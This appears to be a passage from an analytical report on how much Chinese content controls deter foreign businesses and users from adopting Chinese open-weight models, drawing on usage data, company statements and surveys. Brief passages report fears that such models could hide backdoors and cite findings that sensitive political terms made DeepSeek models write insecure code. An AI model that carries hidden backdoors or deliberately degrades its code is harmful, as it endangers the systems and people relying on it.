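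OpenRouter's customers are also unlikely to be typical. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and is skewed towards models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere. The figures exclude use through chatbot apps, through model makers' own programming interfaces and of models that companies run themselves.

In the 2025 study, about 33% of the tokens on Chinese open models went to role-play and 39% to programming and technology. The researchers could not read the prompts and relied on an automatic classification of a small sample. If that classification is roughly right, OpenRouter's data mainly reflects customers who seldom encounter censorship.

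### The 0.1% and the 80%

Ramp, an American company that tracks business spending, has the lowest figure. Its data cover more than 50,000 companies, most of which have many possible suppliers besides DeepSeek. The share paying DeepSeek reached 0.3% in January 2025 and soon fell to 0.1%, or about 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026*.

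The figure covers only payments directly to DeepSeek. It leaves out companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines or pay an American cloud provider to run them. Ramp therefore uses a broader proxy, the share of AI-spending businesses that pay platforms offering open and Chinese models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts this share at 5.8% in June 2026, and Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) puts it at 6.1% in July. Some of those businesses may use only American models there, and the proxy still leaves out companies that host their own models.

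Chinese models do not seem to have replaced American ones at these companies. Ramp found that 96.4% of the businesses on such platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending in June was $248 per employee, roughly 23 times the figure for all businesses that pay for AI.

The 80% figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who said in August 2025 of entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." Readers took this to mean that 80% of American start-ups had chosen Chinese models. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which a16z published later, makes a narrower claim, that 80% is the share "among developers building with open source tools".

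To get the share of all start-ups, one has to multiply:

share using Chinese open models = 0.80 × share using any open model

If a quarter of start-ups use open models, 20% of all start-ups use Chinese ones, and if half do, the figure is 40%. The OpenRouter study found that open models handled about a third of tokens in late 2025, which would give 27%, but the share of tokens is a poor measure of the share of companies. The figure reaches 80% only if every start-up uses open models.

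Ramp's 0.1% and a figure of 20% or more for start-ups can both be right. Ramp counts businesses of all kinds that pay one Chinese developer directly, while a16z describes young technology companies that may use any Chinese model, often without paying its developer.

### Use by country

There is little good data on where users live. Billing addresses suggest that more than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, but a multinational may pay from one office for staff in several countries. TNW reports that Alibaba promotes Qwen through its cloud business in Southeast Asia and Africa, but gives no count of users.

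Website visits give some idea of consumer use worldwide. According to Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026), Chinese sites had 2 to 3% of visits to prominent AI websites in 2024. Their share rose to 13% in February 2025, just after R1's release, and fell to about 6% by August. In the underlying study, price, language support and diplomatic ties explained little of American dominance. Distrust or censorship may explain some of it, but so may habit and better products.

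### The missing counterfactual

These counts can't measure how much the content controls reduce use, because they don't show how many people would use the same models, at the same price, without the controls. If a user in Nairobi gets a refusal and switches to ChatGPT, the earlier download stays in Hugging Face's total, and OpenRouter counts the tokens in the refusal like any others. The counts also leave out companies that read about the censorship and never try the models.

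The growth of Chinese models doesn't show whether censorship hurt adoption either, because the models were also improving and their prices were low. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, China's best open model passed America's in December 2024, about seven months before Chinese models took the lead in downloads. Qwen's downloads would still have grown rapidly even if censorship had driven away a tenth of its potential users.

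Qwen3 is more strictly censored than Qwen2.5, yet Qwen's downloads grew faster after Qwen3 came out. If the stricter censorship drove developers away, the model's improvements attracted more. The number driven away could still have been large, because downloads show only the combined effect.

### The same weights on different servers

A better test is to compare an open-weight model with its developer's hosted service. Both have largely the same controls trained into the weights, but users of the hosted service also send data to the developer, often in China.

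In 2025, Chinese AI websites lost half their share of visits between February and August, while Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads. Similarly, few American businesses pay DeepSeek directly, but many more pay platforms that offer Chinese models. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users go through hosting companies so that their data stays in the United States.

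The downloaded models have succeeded even though censorship is built into their weights. That makes data risk, or something else specific to the hosted services, a likelier main reason for those services' weakness than the censorship in the weights. But censorship could still be a cause, because only the hosted apps have the extra filters. People who visit a chatbot's website are also more likely to ask about the news than developers who download weights to build a shopping assistant.

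A cleaner test would compare use of the same model, on one marketplace and at the same price, when it runs on a Chinese server and on an American one. OpenRouter's public ranking doesn't allow this because it lists tokens by model without separating them by server. Data risk does not deter every customer. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending suppliers in June 2026, and the customers behind that ranking were paying DeepSeek directly and sending it their data.

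### DeepSeek-R1 and Perplexity's version

Perplexity's version of R1, retrained to remove the censorship, comes closer to showing the effect of censorship alone. ChinaFile reports that the company released it within weeks of the original. Both versions were the same size, free to download and able to run outside China. If many developers had disliked the censorship but otherwise wanted R1, Perplexity's version should have been popular.

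There is no good public count of how many people use Perplexity's version of R1, but two rankings set an upper limit on its use. In the download study by Longpre and colleagues, R1 was the most downloaded new model, with 2.8% of the total. The tenth had 0.8%, and Perplexity's version was not in the top ten, so R1 had at least three times as many downloads as Perplexity's version. Perplexity was also not among the ten largest developers of open models in the OpenRouter study. The tenth had 0.82 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek had 14.37 trillion across all its models.

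This suggests that removing the censorship mattered little to developers who had already accepted a Chinese model. The evidence is weak, though, because R1 had a head start and enormous publicity, and DeepSeek kept releasing improved models. The figures may also miss use inside Perplexity's own products. Some developers may have feared that retraining had made the model worse at other tasks, and those who cared most about censorship had reason to doubt that it was completely gone. The comparison also leaves out people who avoided R1 because it was Chinese.

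### What could shift the counts

American companies have started to offer more open models, which could give developers low prices and downloadable weights without the Party's controls. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and it handled 2.51 trillion tokens in its first week, according to OpenRouter's ranking. That is a strong start for a new model, but DeepSeek's leading model handled 77.8 trillion in the same week. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free on OpenRouter, handled 4.56 trillion. The US order against products built on DeepSeek may push some federal suppliers towards American open models.

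If Ergo takes customers from DeepSeek or Qwen, censorship will be only one possible reason, because Ergo also differs in origin, quality and price. A model labelled American may also have been originally trained in China. According to news.baeke.info's account of Hugging Face's summer report, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters are versions of Chinese ones.

Beijing could reduce the supply of Chinese models abroad. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The highest-ranked models are a target, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports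 amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese developers are still publishing models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public while the rules were still a draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for officials to restrict model weights than fear of dissidents, because officials already have the domestic internet under control.

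Whatever its motive, the exemption would affect foreign users. If Chinese companies could sell access to their best models but not release the weights, customers abroad would have to use hosted services. They could no longer retrain those models or keep their data on their own machines, and the developer could filter every answer. Downloads might fall slowly because older weights would still circulate, but the newest Chinese models would no longer be available in the form that has spread most easily.

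## What companies and users say about their choices

Download and spending figures show which models people chose, but not why. Publicly, companies that use Chinese models mostly cite price and quality, while those that refuse them tend to cite data or security. A few have cited propaganda. These statements need careful reading because people who say they don't trust a model can mean different things.

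### Three kinds of trust

A user may distrust a model's answers about China, its answers in general, or its safety as software. Censorship directly damages trust in answers about China. A historian who gets the Party's version of Tiananmen has good reason to stop asking Qwen about Chinese history, but can still use it to translate invoices. Trust in the model's other answers suffers only if the user suspects that the developer has slanted those too. The safety risks are leaked data and hidden flaws in the code a model writes, and these could exist even in a model that answers frankly about Tiananmen.

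Some users in China trust different chatbots for different topics. For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen preferred Chinese tools, some because their data would stay in the country. But a lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on the Chinese government's shortcomings, because Chinese chatbots gave only template answers. A graduate student normally used DeepSeek to keep her information in China, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out.

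The 20 people interviewed in Shanghai cannot represent foreign users, who have the opposite worry about where their data goes. But the interviews show that someone can recognise a model's censorship, dislike it and still use the model for other things.

### Lambert's argument about closed training data

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who later co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued in May 2025 that many Western companies avoid Chinese models even when they could run them on their own machines. In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, he writes that some of these companies know that weights alone cannot send data back to the developer. He concludes that these companies avoid the models because they fear what the model writes, since data transfer cannot explain their refusal.

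Companies worry that code from a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden way into their systems. They also worry, more vaguely, about the "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems". Lambert knows of no evidence of tampering, but Chinese developers do not release their training data, so nobody can rule it out. Companies expect the risk to grow as AI matters more to geopolitics. Lambert thinks a large IT department can reasonably refuse such a risk.

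Only the worry about Chinese values overlaps with censorship. In a post about Lambert's argument, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) connects the two by adding that Qwen3 has built-in opinions on Taiwan's status. A cautious buyer who sees that a developer has shaped a model's answers on one subject may wonder whether it has shaped answers on others. But Lambert doubts that many companies care how a model handles questions about China. He points out that DeepSeek's chat model was among the most permissive in tests by SpeechMap.ai, a project that records which controversial requests models refuse.

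Removing the censorship would not answer the main objection, because Perplexity's version of R1 still depends on training data that DeepSeek has not published. Yet Lambert reports that people often regard it as "good enough" for now. It may reassure them partly because it carries an American company's name.

Closed data cannot be the whole explanation either. Meta and Google do not publish the full training data for their open models, Llama and Gemma, but the obstacle Lambert mentions for those models is restrictive licences. Companies evidently find the same secrecy more worrying when the developer is Chinese.

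Lambert calls his evidence hearsay, since companies rarely announce what they have decided not to use. He also acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter because he works on OLMo, a competing open model.

By November 2025 he was describing rapid adoption. He told The Wire China that the public examples were "just the tip of the iceberg" and that highly valued American start-ups were beginning to train on Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek. He also wrote, in a passage that Willison reposted that month, that a growing share of "cutting edge mindshare" was shifting to China. In these remarks he did not withdraw his earlier argument, which was mainly about large organisations. Start-ups may adopt the models more readily because they have fewer people who can block the decision.

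### Companies that have given reasons

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app and did not offer it in its store. According to Reuters, his reasons included concerns about "data going back to China" and about content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda.

Microsoft had nevertheless made R1 available on Azure, its cloud platform, according to Mezha's *Microsoft bans its employees from using Chinese DeepSeek chatbot*. It also published a retrained R1, although SpeechMap found that this version refused more requests outright than any other model based on DeepSeek's V3. The company evidently took the model's answers seriously, but it is unclear from Smith's statement whether propaganda alone would have led to the ban. He was also speaking to senators at a hearing about competition with China,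 where mentioning propaganda had no downside for him.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was "very good" and also "fast and cheap", according to *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* (Lung, 2025). The agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, so Airbnb had experience with alternatives.

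In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China wrote to Chesky about three risks, the first of which was censorship. They warned that American developers might be "unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls". They also cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that politically sensitive terms made DeepSeek's models more likely to write insecure code. That finding would link censorship to the security of the code a model writes.

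Airbnb's Chesky said lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). His quoted defense was that Airbnb was not Alibaba's customer and gave Chinese companies no data. A chatbot that handles refunds has little reason to discuss Taiwan's status, although the subject could come up with customers in Taipei.

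In its November report on the committees' investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said American companies adopt Chinese models for their cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. The finding is credible partly because both chairmen want Chinese models out of federal contract work. But the committees studied only three companies, all of which had already adopted the models, so the report cannot explain why other companies refused.

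IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what the three companies told investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Replacing one model could take six months, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. It therefore keeps using those by choice, and censorship has evidently not been a strong enough reason to stop.

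Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, customers could not consider its origin or censorship when deciding whether to use Composer 2. Anysphere may have expected customers to object to a Chinese model, or it may have been keeping an ordinary trade secret.

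Companies also cite price and performance in more sensitive work. Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3 and reported lower costs and better performance on legal tasks, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. A lawyer advising on US bans on imports from Xinjiang would have reason to check what the base model had learned about the region.

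Public bodies have similar reasons for caution. Nathan Benaich, a London investor, told The Wire China that concerns about Chinese models matter most for government and high-stakes business uses, citing security and unwanted behaviour that a model might have learned in training. Yet Univa, a South Korean company that processes documents for government departments, said Qwen had cut its costs by 30%. Abeja, the state-funded Japanese company whose model repeated Beijing's claim to the Senkaku islands, also chose Qwen. Having government clients or state funding evidently does not stop companies from using a Chinese base model, even in countries that have restricted or criticised Chinese technology.

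### Users who say they don't care

Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that censorship does not seem to be a primary concern for many Western users in research and business. He argues that businesses use AI for questions such as "Where is my order?" and seldom for questions about Tiananmen. The adopters' accounts support him on customer service and coding, but his argument is weaker for publishers, schools and researchers who work on China.

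Some posts on Reddit's DeepSeek forum dismiss concerns about censorship. One user wrote that China's "internal matters are not mine", and another cared only about "an equally good or superior product for cheaper". A third accused people who kept testing the censorship of clogging the servers for students who needed help with their work. These users knew about the censorship and accepted it, so their posts are better evidence of indifference than a download by someone who never noticed it. But the forum probably underrepresents people who left DeepSeek because of its answers.

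Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told ChinaFile that outside the United States and China, American companies will benefit from being American, but Chinese companies "probably won't be punished for being Chinese". He expects people around the world to judge a product mainly by its performance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lambert, who was writing about Western companies.

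Performance can also explain why customers leave Chinese models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told ChinaFile that some American businesses tried DeepSeek and then switched to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Once an American model is cheap enough, a company can avoid Chinese models without deciding which of its worries about China is serious.

### What surveys have measured

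Surveys reach people who have never spoken publicly about their choices. Two reports by the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin, *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026) and *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026), draw on the same telephone survey for Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) covers start-ups. Chen's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports a poll of the public by the London consultancy Public First. The Wire China reports a survey by Artificial Analysis, an American company that tests AI models.

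| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, summer 2026 | German companies with 20 or more staff that use AI | Which AI applications they use | ChatGPT 76%, DeepSeek 2%, Qwen 1% |
| Bitkom, summer 2026 | 603 German companies with 20 or more staff | Countries whose AI they would prefer to use | Germany 96%, US 41%, China 12% |
| Bitkom, December 2026 | German start-ups | Use of Chinese models | One in five |
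| Public First, June 2026 | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries, excluding China | Trust minus distrust, by country of AI | US +16, China −8 |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2025 | AI users | Openness to Chinese models hosted outside China | Up to 82% |

German companies' low use of DeepSeek may largely reflect the popularity of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot rather than distrust of Chinese models. None of the companies surveyed reported using France's Mistral, which has no Chinese content controls. Companies may also be using Chinese models inside other products without knowing it. Start-ups seem more willing to use Chinese models, and more than a third of them train their own models, which gives them more reason to consider open weights.

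Among German companies, 87% say it is important where AI comes from. Over a year, the share that would prefer Chinese AI fell from 18% to 12%, and the share that would prefer American AI fell from 51% to 41%. Chinese censorship cannot explain the drop in preference for American AI, but a general wish to depend less on foreign suppliers could explain both drops.

In Public First's poll, at least 40% of respondents in Canada, Britain and France thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, yet Chinese AI had a negative trust score across the survey. The score doesn't show what people distrusted about Chinese AI or how many had no opinion. A score of −8, for example, could come from 10% trust and 18% distrust, or from 46% trust and 54% distrust.

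The Artificial Analysis survey comes closer to separating the reasons because it specified where the model would be hosted. Up to 82% of respondents were open to using a Chinese model on servers outside China. The remaining 18% or more would include anyone who objected to censorship in the weights, but also people who feared backdoors, avoided Chinese products in general or preferred another model. If respondents took censorship in the weights into account, it alone deterred only a minority of them. However, customers of a benchmarking company may be more technical than most AI users, and being open to a model doesn't mean a legal department will approve it.

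### Why worry and use can diverge

Companies that state a worry in a survey may not act on it, since doing so may mean paying more for a model or accepting a worse one. Although 96% of German companies would like to use German AI, 64% would accept no drawbacks for it, such as a higher price or fewer features. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies will ignore security and safety for a lower upfront cost. His complaint applies at least as well to censorship, which most businesses will encounter less often than security problems.

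A company's choice of AI model may not reflect its employees' opinions. An engineer who has no objection to Qwen may be unable to use it because the company's lawyers have blocked Chinese suppliers. An employee who dislikes Chinese censorship may use Cursor every day without knowing that it relies on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Some people also use Chinese models only for tasks they consider safe. Someone who writes code with DeepSeek but reads about Taiwan elsewhere can give it a low trust score and still use it heavily.

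### How an experiment could separate the reasons

None of these surveys isolates censorship from Chinese origin and data risk. An experiment could do so by offering people a model for a real task and randomly varying its description: the developer's country, the location of the servers, the price, and whether the model refuses or slants answers about Chinese politics. Researchers would then compare people who saw the same description except for the censorship:

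effect of censorship = share choosing the model described as uncensored − share choosing it described as censored

If about half of participants normally chose the model, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. They would also have to check that participants believed the descriptions, since many might doubt that a Chinese model was uncensored or assume that a censored one was Chinese. An American product built on Qwen would be a realistic example of a censored model from an American company.

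Descriptions would measure the effect of knowing about censorship, which may differ from the effect of encountering it. To measure the effect of encountering it, researchers could give people either R1 or a retrained version, under the same neutral name and on the same servers, to use for their own work for a month. The two versions would have to perform equally well on ordinary tasks, or the test would measure the side effects of retraining. Participants would then decide whether to keep the model, and researchers could see whether those who received censored answers were more likely to give it up.
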